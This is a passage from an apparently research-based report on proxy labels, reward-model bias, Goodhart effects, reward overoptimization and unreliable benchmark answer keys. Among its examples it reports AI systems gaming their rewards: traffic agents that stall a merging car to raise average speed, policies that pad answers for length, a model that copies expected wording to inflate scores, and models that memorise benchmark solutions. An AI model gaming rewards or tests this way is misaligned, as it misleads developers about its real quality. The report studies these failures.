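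Guerdan, Wu and colleagues are more optimistic about missing information in annotation tasks, where they think people and models could complement each other. This assumes that a person takes part in the final decision. When developers train a policy, the reward model replaces the rater, so any information that only the rater had is lost.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose a health system spends $1,000 per unit of need on patients in group A and $800 on patients in group B. It offers extra care to anyone whose predicted spending reaches $4,500. Patients in group A qualify when their need reaches 4.5 units, but patients in group B don't qualify until theirs reaches about 5.6.

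Billing accidents might also add random error, typically moving a patient's total up or down by $500. One patient's bill could then be quite misleading, but the typical error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of records, to about $50 for 100 patients and $5 for 10,000. With enough records, a model will learn almost exactly what patients with a need of 5 cost, which is $5,000 in group A and $4,000 in group B. It will then admit those in group A and turn away those in group B, although they are equally sick. More data will only make its estimate of the $1,000 difference more precise.

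An analyst cannot detect the problem from the bills alone. A patient who costs $4,000 might be in group A with a need of 4 or in group B with a need of 5, and an analyst who saw lower spending in group B could conclude that its members were healthier. A percentage shortfall like this one also does more harm in programs for the very sick. If the cutoff doubles to $9,000, the gap in need between the two groups' thresholds doubles from about 1.1 units to 2.25.

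Raters' errors can also be random or systematic. A rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button adds random error. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that a rater's state of mind may cause systematic error. They suggest that raters under sustained strain, perhaps after reading a great deal of distressing material, may come to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

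They estimate the effect as follows. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in such a state, and the state raises the chance that they pick the comforting answer by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. With f at 0.20 and δ at 0.15, the shift is 0.03, which takes an evenly matched pair from 0.50 to 0.53. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer, so the fitted difference moves from zero to

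ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12

This figure is illustrative, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the values of f and δ and assumed that the reward model fits the pair exactly. They acknowledge that the real size of the effect has not been measured, and they have no direct evidence that people who rank AI answers undergo such a shift at all. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, which resemble preference ranking in how companies organize the work.

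A shift of 0.12 is small for one pair, but it could matter if it recurred across every conversation about grief or loneliness, and later training could enlarge it. It would also be hard to detect, because an auditor would need about 1,100 independent comparisons to tell 0.53 from 0.50 with reasonable confidence, and raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting prompts are not independent. In another of the paper's illustrations, raters work in clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 inside each cluster, and 1,000 of them provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. On those assumptions, the auditor would need one comparison from each of about 23,000 raters. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal a bias they share, since it would lead them to give the same answers.

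Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest testing the hypothesis by looking for preferences that drift during a rater's session or after a run of sensitive prompts, while controlling for topic, model version and changes in instructions. If the labels stay stable under those controls, the hypothesis loses support. The most direct test would compare each rater's preferences with their exposure to disturbing content, but only companies hold the records it requires.

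### Whether a wrong label is a mistake or a choice

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider reward misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable," for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. It takes designers a lot of effort to think through even the circumstances they can foresee. They cannot yet express some of what they care about in a form that a learning system can use. They may also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to revise the reward when they know more. On this view, relabeling is a normal part of running the system, much like renegotiating a contract, and no version of the label is final.

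Improving one measure in isolation can make unmeasured results worse. A school that pays teachers for test scores gets more test preparation and less teaching of what the tests don't cover. Economists have shown that an employer in this position may do better with weaker rewards for the measurable task. This suggests that giving a reward model a much better label for one quality, such as factual accuracy, could make answers worse in ways that nobody scores.

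Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also don't expect better rewards to be enough. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to draw on norms and institutions outside the reward. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because custom and law supply the missing terms and the worker knows that breaking the vase would have consequences. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase.

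Some error is unavoidable, but developers are still responsible for the errors they could have avoided. The data behind the health-cost algorithm included diagnoses as well as bills, so its developers could have chosen a label based on chronic conditions from the start.

Passi and Barocas agree that any translation of a goal into a label is imperfect, but they pay more attention to each translation's effects. At CarCorp, matching leads to dealers would have given each applicant a better chance of a loan, but it would also have reproduced any prejudices the dealers had. The 500-point cutoff might have introduced dealers to applicants unlike those they had financed before, but it would have excluded everyone below it, including people some dealers would have accepted. Neither was a correct label that the team had missed. If Passi and Barocas are right, relabeling is partly a change of policy,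 and anyone who proposes it should defend the values behind the new label as well as its accuracy.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, doubt that a system's failures always stem from its objective. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture," although the failure looks technical. Managers could have checked whether safety drivers were paying attention but rarely did.

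Another case does involve a proxy. The M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept the developers from getting patient records, so they relied on official guidelines and journal articles. The advice was often too general to be useful, and no doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients before the project closed. A better label would have required the patient records.

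Raji and Dobbe also reject the assumption that designers mean well. A company may know that its objective harms other people and keep it because it is profitable. In that case the label may match the company's intended target perfectly, and relabeling will achieve nothing until someone with power over the system wants a different target. Their short paper discusses only a few accidents, so it cannot show how often institutions are at fault, but it gives auditors a reason to find out who benefits from the current label before they design a new one.

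*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) takes the most skeptical view of relabeling. It argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, not of the algorithm inside it. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders test whether the scores predict job performance. One video-interview tool scored the same recording much higher after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. If employers use such tools to avoid facing the failures of their hiring process, making the tools fair is "a bandage for a bandage." A new label could likewise improve a system that should not be used at all. Narayanan concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms.

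Wang, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues list seven flaws in decision systems of this kind, including the mismatch between target and label, and argue that redesign cannot easily remove them. Even if a college could predict perfectly which students will drop out, it would not know whom to help, because one student may be struggling with the work and another may be moving to a different city. The health-cost case counts against the strongest reading of their argument, because changing the label removed most of the bias that the manufacturer had measured, at least in past records.

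Narayanan also doubts that anyone can fully state the target in advance, which challenges the first step of an audit. The essay draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators learn what they value by choosing between particular policies and cannot usefully rank their values in the abstract. A conventional decision model needs a goal from the start. If officials cannot supply one, engineers may choose whichever one is technically convenient.

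The essay does not consider generative AI. Preference data may have an advantage there, because raters can choose between particular answers without first stating a principle, much as Lindblom's administrators choose between policies. Unlike those administrators, though, the raters are contractors with no authority to decide how an assistant should treat its users. Training a reward model on thousands of their choices can produce a standard that nobody deliberately adopted.

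Narayanan suggests combining deliberation about a decision system's goals with building and testing the model, so that people can see what a goal leads to before they commit to it. An AI developer could similarly draft the target and ask the people responsible for the assistant to judge difficult cases, such as the message to the sister. If the draft implies a verdict that they reject on reflection, they would revise the draft before collecting more labels.

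## Working out what optimization does to a biased proxy

A proxy label can be faulty from the start, or the fault can appear only when someone pursues the proxy. Medical costs understated Black patients' needs before any hospital ranked patients by cost, whereas rat tails in Hanoi were decent evidence of dead rats until officials paid for them. An auditor who finds a gap between a label and its intended target needs to know which kind of fault it is, because the remedies differ. A better label can fix a fault that was there from the start, but one that appears later may remain after relabeling. The developer may then have to reduce the optimization pressure, which is how hard a system searches for high proxy scores or how hard its developers train it toward them.

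### The four Goodhart effects

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they describe four kinds.

Regressional Goodhart arises because an imperfect proxy contains noise. A scout who signs the top scorer in a single match gets a player who is probably good and was probably also lucky that day. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable unless the measure is exact.

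Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes cases into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, which makes it a poor guide to damage in the worst storms. A modeler can cause the same problem by fitting a straight line to a relationship that curves outside the observed range.

In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the connection between proxy and goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score long answers highly. A policy can then raise its score by padding its answers without adding information.

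Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals, such as the Hanoi residents who collected the bounty. The health program would have been an example if clinics had ordered unneeded tests to push their patients over the cutoff.

The health-cost algorithm can be read as the same kind of failure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, a decision maker accepts every case whose proxy reaches a cutoff, as the hospital did at the 97th percentile. They also describe a metric that depends on both the goal and a cause the decision maker has ignored. Medical costs fit this description because they depend on both illness and access to care, so choosing patients with high costs partly selects for good access. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as a worse form of regressional Goodhart, or as extremal Goodhart if the ignored cause is distributed differently from the error the decision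 maker assumed.

On the other reading, the problem was only mismeasurement. Their definition requires optimization to cause the collapse, but the bills already showed the spending gap before anyone ranked patients. No patient gamed the score, and the model did nothing to raise costs. If the hospital had computed the scores and never used them, Black and white patients with equal scores would still have differed in health.

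Mismeasurement better explains where the bias came from. But applying a cutoff to the wrong numbers denied people places in the program, and a stricter cutoff can make the same label error matter more. A small worked example separates the effect of the mismeasurement from that of the cutoff.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose an answer's quality and the error in its score are independent, and each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.

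The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. The proxy score has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that score on average, and the chosen answer's true quality averages about 1.25. That is better than the average answer's quality of 0, but worse than the 1.77 a perfect judge would average.

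Gao and co-authors derive the general rule for this case. When both averages are zero, an answer with proxy score s has an expected quality of

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the standard deviation of the error doubles to 2, the winner's score rises to about 3.95 while its quality falls to about 0.79. But under these assumptions, expected quality always rises with the score, so regressional Goodhart alone cannot make further selection harmful.

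This reassuring result depends on the error being normally distributed. Very large values from a normal distribution are so rare that a high score almost always combines moderately high quality with a moderately high error. For a score of 10, a quality of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as an average answer with an error of 10. Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values much more often. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for large x. One answer in 1,000 then has an error above 10, but only about one in 3.5 million has a quality above 5. Answers that score 10 or more have an average quality of about 0.3, and those that score 100 or more average about 0.03.

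Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of answers scoring above a cutoff returns to the overall average as the cutoff rises, so the gain from selection disappears. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

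They then tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, to see which condition was more realistic. The scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked close to normally distributed. They also searched for strings with extreme scores and found only modest scores, though no search can cover every possible string.

Even light-tailed error can limit how far selection raises quality if the error depends on quality. In one of the paper's counterexamples, quality is standard normal. Scores are exact for answers with quality above 1 or below −1, but have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for answers in between. The error averages zero at every level of quality. The highest scores still come almost entirely from middle-range answers with large positive errors, because these are more common than answers whose quality is that high. As selection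 gets stronger, average quality therefore levels off at about 1, the top of the middle range, instead of rising without limit. The paper puts the limit at zero, but very high scores favor the better answers within the range. Kwa and co-authors suspect that some dependence between error and quality explains why Gao's team saw quality fall under optimization even though reward models appear to have light tails.

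So far the error has not depended on the type of answer. Now suppose that answers come in two dialects of equal average quality, and that every answer in one dialect has 0.5 subtracted from its proxy score. The difference between two answers' scores has a standard deviation of 2, because it combines four independent quantities with a variance of 1 each. The penalized answer's score is therefore lower by a quarter of a standard deviation on average, and it wins only about 40 percent of comparisons with answers in the other dialect. Label bias has this effect even without any search. Subtracting 0.5 from every answer's score would leave the ranking unchanged, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out about constant errors.

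The bias matters more when the developer selects from more answers. If the policy writes eight answers in each dialect and the developer keeps the highest-scoring of the 16, the penalized dialect wins about 34 percent of the time. With 500 answers in each, its share falls to about 24 percent. The penalty is still half a point, but the top scores are closer together in the larger pool, so losing half a point drops an answer below more of its competitors.

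Training a policy has a similar effect. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes RLHF as exponential tilting, which multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(λ × reward), and shows that it can amplify errors in the reward. A larger λ means more optimization pressure. In the dialect example, tilting raises average quality from 0 to λ and multiplies the odds of the penalized dialect by exp(−λ/2). A policy that initially used each dialect half the time would use the penalized one 27 percent of the time at λ = 2 and 12 percent at λ = 4. Average quality would keep improving, so a developer who tracked only the average would not notice that one dialect was disappearing.

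In this example, the label is flawed from the start, and optimization makes the consequences larger. The health-cost case has the same structure, although the hospital's single cutoff applied a fixed, modest amount of selection.

### When a more accurate model is worse

A developer can also optimize for a proxy just by predicting it more accurately. In Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' arrest example, adding the neighborhood as an input improved predictions of arrest but worsened predictions of crime. They prove a general rule that explains this result.

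Take a small model that predicts the label from inputs X, and a larger one that also uses Z. The true outcome is Y, such as crime where the label is arrest. The researchers compare the average squared errors of the two models in predicting Y and show that

error with Z − error without Z = G − 2C

G is the extra variation that Z brings to the predictions, and it can't be negative. C is the average covariance between the larger model's predictions and the true outcome among cases with the same X. If C is zero or negative, Z moves the predictions in a useless or wrong direction and the larger model is worse. If C is positive, the larger model is better only when C exceeds half of G.

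For a single input Z, they give a condition that is easier to apply. Among cases that are alike in the other inputs, Z should be left out if it is positively correlated with the label and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. This holds when the model's prediction is linear in Z. In the arrest example, neighborhood meets this condition if it has little effect on behavior.

The correlation with the label can be computed from the data, but the correlation with the true outcome usually can't. When the researchers tried the idea on 25,918 felony arrest cases, they had to simulate who went on to offend, and whether leaving out the neighborhood helped or hurt depended on what they assumed about offending. The usual advice to give a model all the available data is sound when a label's errors are purely random and independent, because extra information then generally helps,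 but it isn't sound for biased labels.

They also studied a case in which the true outcome was recorded, using a privacy-protecting synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other on only the 128 that described patients' current health. The smaller model placed more patients with at least three chronic illnesses in the program at every capacity they tried, and more Black patients too. Better inputs reduced the harm even though both models used the same biased label, but the researchers still recommend collecting the true outcome where possible.

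A reward model takes in the whole text of an answer, so its developer cannot drop dialect or tone the way an analyst drops a column of past costs. A larger reward model may also learn subtler features that sway raters but shouldn't. The proof covers squared error in predicting an outcome, so the same formula may not hold for models trained on comparisons.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

Label bias distorts how much each quality counts, and some proxies omit a quality altogether. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the second case mathematically, where a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot a reward that depends on only some of them. True utility rises with every attribute, resources are limited, and each attribute has a lowest possible value.

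Their first theorem is that if a robot keeps increasing the proxy reward until the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute, and earn more reward.

They illustrate the model with a content feed whose designer values ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and wants to maximize their sum. No value can go below zero, and the squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and the reward counts only revenue and engagement. The algorithm first raises revenue and engagement without reducing the other two, which takes the total from 16 to 19.5. After it reaches the limit,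 it can raise them further only by reducing diversity and well-being. The total peaks at 20, when all four values are 5, but the algorithm continues until diversity and well-being reach zero and the other two reach about 7.1. The proxy has then more than tripled, from 4 to 14.1, while the designer's total has fallen to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which the damage has no limit. For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a compact set, which here means one that includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. If so, optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility below any given level, provided that an attribute the proxy omits can fall low enough.

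Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't show that actual attributes can fall low enough to do harm. In Neth's example, utility is happiness (x) plus beauty (y), neither can go below zero, and resources require that 2^x + 2^y be at most 20. A robot that maximizes happiness alone will end with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. If both began at 2, utility rises from 4 to about 4.25. Although compactness holds, the lower limit on beauty keeps utility from falling.

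The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. Pursuing the wrong measure can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires every best feasible state to keep at least one feature that the proxy omits above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then cannot produce the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present one. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature be above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with this feature at its minimum be worse than the present. Optimizing the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. The example meets only Minimal Balance if it starts with 2 each of happiness and beauty. If it starts with 3 each, it meets both, since utility would fall from 6 to 4.25.

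People can judge whether Actual Balance holds in a particular case. A university department that rewards the number of papers might ask whether any number of trivial papers, however large, would be better than what it publishes today. If not, and if the reward ignores significance, then rewarding quantity will eventually do harm. Neth acknowledges that such results cover only the long run and do not show how soon the harm will arrive.

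All of these theorems assume that the optimizer can adjust each feature freely, within its resources. Real features are often hard to separate. An assistant that gives correct medical advice usually has to read the question carefully, and careful reading also improves features that the reward omits. An agent changes features through its actions, and one action usually changes many features at once. A proxy that covers enough of what people value may therefore be safe to optimize as long as the agent can't separate the covered features from the rest. A more capable agent can find actions that separate them, so the proxy can safely contain less error. The outcome depends partly on whether developers improve their proxies faster than agents learn to separate features, which the theorems do not address.

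An early experiment shows how such a separation can happen. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They varied the size of the agents' networks and, in some tasks, the length of training or the precision of their actions.

In one traffic task, cars joined a highway from a ramp. The true goal included short commutes, but the reward was average speed. Small networks let the ramp car merge, which briefly slowed the others. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then moved faster, which raised the average speed, but the average commute also rose because the people in the ramp car were stuck. Higher speeds had gone with shorter commutes until an agent was capable enough to find an action that increased both average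 speed and average commute time.

For five of the nine flawed rewards, true reward fell as agents became more capable, and for four of these it fell suddenly, as the agent's strategy changed. The other four rewards caused no decline. One of them rewarded the pilot in an Atari game for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and more capable agents both flew better and scored more points. A flawed reward therefore does not guarantee failure, but good results from a weaker agent are poor evidence that a stronger one will do well.

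Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, take the argument to its extreme by considering an agent that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed reward based only on outcomes. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the result of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal and the result of acting with no knowledge. Random behavior is usually harmless because doing serious damage takes competence; a robot acting at random, for example, will probably just fall over.

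They prove that avoiding catastrophe under their conditions requires a minimum amount of information about what people want. This minimum grows roughly with the product of the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome and the number of safe outcomes the agent needs in case some are out of reach. For an agent that maintains a power grid's software, they suggest that the number of safe outcomes needed might be in the millions or billions. They also prove that a limited amount of optimization can improve on the starting point even when the reward contains very little information, a result they call Goldilocks' Law.

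The main theorem's weak point is its assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is far from how people's values work. An extension lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and the paper argues that the amount of information required is still prohibitive. Even this extension leaves out most of what a language model could infer from its training text about what people want. The result shows that a capable agent can fail disastrously on a reward that looks good, but the estimate of how much information would prevent this depends heavily on the assumptions.

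### Measuring how far optimization helps

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements for reward models in 2022, using versions of GPT-3. Human labels were too expensive for the number of tests they wanted, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels. They then optimized against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

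They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of log(P/Q), where P is the probability of the answer under the new policy and Q its probability under the old one. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 1.84 for 16 answers. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

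best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures the initial gain and β measures how quickly it erodes, with separate values for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, then used it to correctly predict results for n up to 60,000.

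Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the initial gain mainly to regressional Goodhart. They attribute the later decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the policy's answers become unlike those in the reward model's training data. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion but did not overoptimize more, which seems at odds with the results of Pan and colleagues. However, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned language models that already wrote decent answers and compared only two policy sizes, while Pan and colleagues trained agents in simulators across a much wider range of sizes.

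Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fit those results well, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose and then fell under best-of-n sampling.

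A decline is not inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies selection among finished answers and, according to *Optimizing the Score*, identifies four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a recovery. The outcome depends on which answers the error favors. *Optimizing the Score* also cites a case in which a prompt change raised a model's score for the quality of its reasons from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The model had learned to copy the expected wording but identified defects no more precisely than before.

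The newest scaling law adds the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that in a simple model the gain in true reward can be no larger than

σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Moving the policy further from its starting point eventually stops helping, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better answers. As a rough rule, K should grow in step with log(pM). If p were one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons would support a KL divergence of about 5.7, which best-of-n sampling reaches at around 800 answers.

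They tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score rose almost linearly with √log M, which increases by only about 40 percent over that range. For the smallest proxy, log M fit about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

These measurements are more relevant to overoptimization than to label bias. In the experiments with gold models, the labels come from the gold score, so the curves show how far a proxy fails to learn its labels but not how far the labels differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues describe the mismatch between labels and human intent as a separate source of overoptimization that their setup cannot capture. The 2026 experiment cannot capture it either. If its gold model penalized a dialect, a policy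 that stopped using the dialect would get a higher gold score, and the curve would show an improvement.

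## Finding an independent measure of the intended target

To detect a hidden penalty on a dialect, an auditor needs evidence of answer quality that is independent of the reward model and its training labels. In the health-cost study, blood pressure and blood sugar readings provided independent evidence of patients' health.

### What makes a measure independent

The blood tests were a good check on the cost label because they came from a laboratory, where errors have little to do with the reasons a bill comes out too low. A badly calibrated machine could make a test result wrong, but it would be unrelated to a patient's lack of transport, which can lower a bill. The tests were also relevant to health, since doctors have good evidence that high blood sugar damages it. A second year of bills would have failed as a check because it understates need for the same reasons as the first. A patient's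 phone number would also have failed because it has no link to health, even though it shares no errors with the bills.

How independent a measure is depends on which error the auditor suspects. A new group of contractors is a good check for careless labeling by a few of the original ones. But if the suspected error is a preference for confident prose that most people share, the new group will have it too, and agreement between the groups is only weak evidence that the labels are accurate.

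Several imperfect measures are more useful than one if their errors have different causes. Suppose an auditor wants to know which of two answers is better, and each available measure picks the wrong one 20 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, three measures are all right 51.2 percent of the time and all wrong 0.8 percent of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 98 percent of the time. But if half of each measure's errors have a common cause, such as polished writing, that makes all three wrong together, they are right only 86 percent of the time when they agree, even though each measure alone is still wrong 20 percent of the time.

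*IdeaTaste* (2026) used two measures together to test whether AI models have good taste in research. It had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared these with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models took up the communities' tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. This result is ambiguous on its own, because a proposal might match no published paper because it was a good idea nobody else had thought of. So experts also reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They rated the AI proposals furthest behind the papers on expected success, and the proposals with no human counterpart did worst. The unmatched proposals were therefore more likely weak than overlooked. The two measures are not fully independent, though, since a fashion in the field could influence both what people publish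 and what reviewers like.

### Four candidates for a reward model

| Measure | Cost | Coverage | Error it may share with the original raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New judgments by experts with time and tools | High for every answer | Questions that experts can settle | A liking for fluent or familiar answers, and assumptions common in the field |
| Tasks with checkable answers | High to write, low to run | Mathematics, code and other questions with a definite answer | Mistakes in an answer key that people wrote, but little influence from style |
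| Later outcomes for users | Months of waiting, and users' consent | Users whom the developer can follow | Large if users report on themselves, small for outcomes such as exam results |
| Written criteria applied one at a time | Low if an AI model applies them | Any answer, but only the qualities somebody thought to write down | Whatever sways the person or model applying them |

### How far experts agree

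An expert who can look things up and run calculations will catch mistakes that a contractor misses. But experts can disagree a great deal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research by comparing their judgments with those of humans. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores.

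The researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time when they judged alone, barely more than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and agreement afterwards was 49 percent. It reached 68 percent only for revised judgments in which the researcher also reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then built a benchmark from the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that another researcher would match its labels 77 percent of the time. The estimate is partly simulated because often no other single researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. For the 50 pairs where someone had, agreement was 83 percent.

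So the 77 percent describes only cases that somebody felt sure about. An auditor who filters expert judgments this way gets cleaner data but loses the close calls. That is a serious loss when looking for label bias, because a half-point penalty on a dialect changes the winner only when two answers are within half a point of each other.

More time would have resolved some of the disagreements. Recordings of the discussions showed that one researcher had misread the proposal in 17 percent of cases and was unaware of earlier work in another 9 percent. The first reading allowed 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and a commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that *TASTE* had given its judges enough resources to form a considered opinion. But more time would not necessarily settle the 23 percent of disagreements that came from different expectations about what would work, or the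 21 percent that came from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. Even at this pace, the scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each pair in the benchmark.

### When the answer key is wrong

Tasks with definite answers seem to avoid such disputes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Alignment via Generalization* that the ideal case is a proof. When a sound program checks the proof of an exactly stated theorem, the test and the target are the same. Most answer keys are less reliable than a proof checker because people wrote them.

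*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics from experts who had worked out the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, for under $3 each on average. The team had at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the human solutions to those problems, and the model had been right each time.

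The team discovered the errors because the model disagreed with the answer key. If the model and an expert had made the same mistake, nobody would have checked the key. The two are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer when the answer is a number nobody could guess, unless their mistakes have a common origin. That is possible here because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

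Errors of this kind are also common in published tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review apparent mistakes by AI models on six benchmarks. In the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 cases reviewed came from errors in the question, the answer key or the grading program. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key listed √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On CritPt, an expert-written benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 32 to 88 percent after the physicists supplied new solutions and repaired or dropped faulty questions. For four of the six benchmarks, however, the review covered only questions on which the model had failed every attempt, so it could not detect wrong answers that had been marked right.

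Programming benchmarks have both problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs from real software projects, and a model's fix counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Three software developers screened each task in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs the benchmark, now labels it "flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which also mentions an earlier estimate that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were faulty.

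OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the audit that most damaged the benchmark's reputation. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4 percent), which is 16 percent of the whole benchmark even if the other 362 problems are sound. In one, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a working fix would fail if it used a different name.

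OpenAI also found that every leading model it probed could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. If a model has trained on a benchmark's answers, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill, however good the tests are. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass.

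METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, looked for that second kind of error in SWE-bench Verified by paying four maintainers of the original projects to review repairs that had passed the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not have accepted many of these pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes. In physics, *PHYRD* (2026) similarly warns that numerical agreement alone does not establish that an analytical argument is valid.

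Checkable tasks are still a good way to find out whether a reward model scores a well-written wrong answer higher than a plain correct one, because errors in an answer key seldom have anything to do with style. Auditors should have someone recheck the key wherever it differs from a strong model's answer, along with a random sample of the cases where the two match. Questions like the one about the furious message to a sister have no answer key.

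### Later outcomes and written criteria

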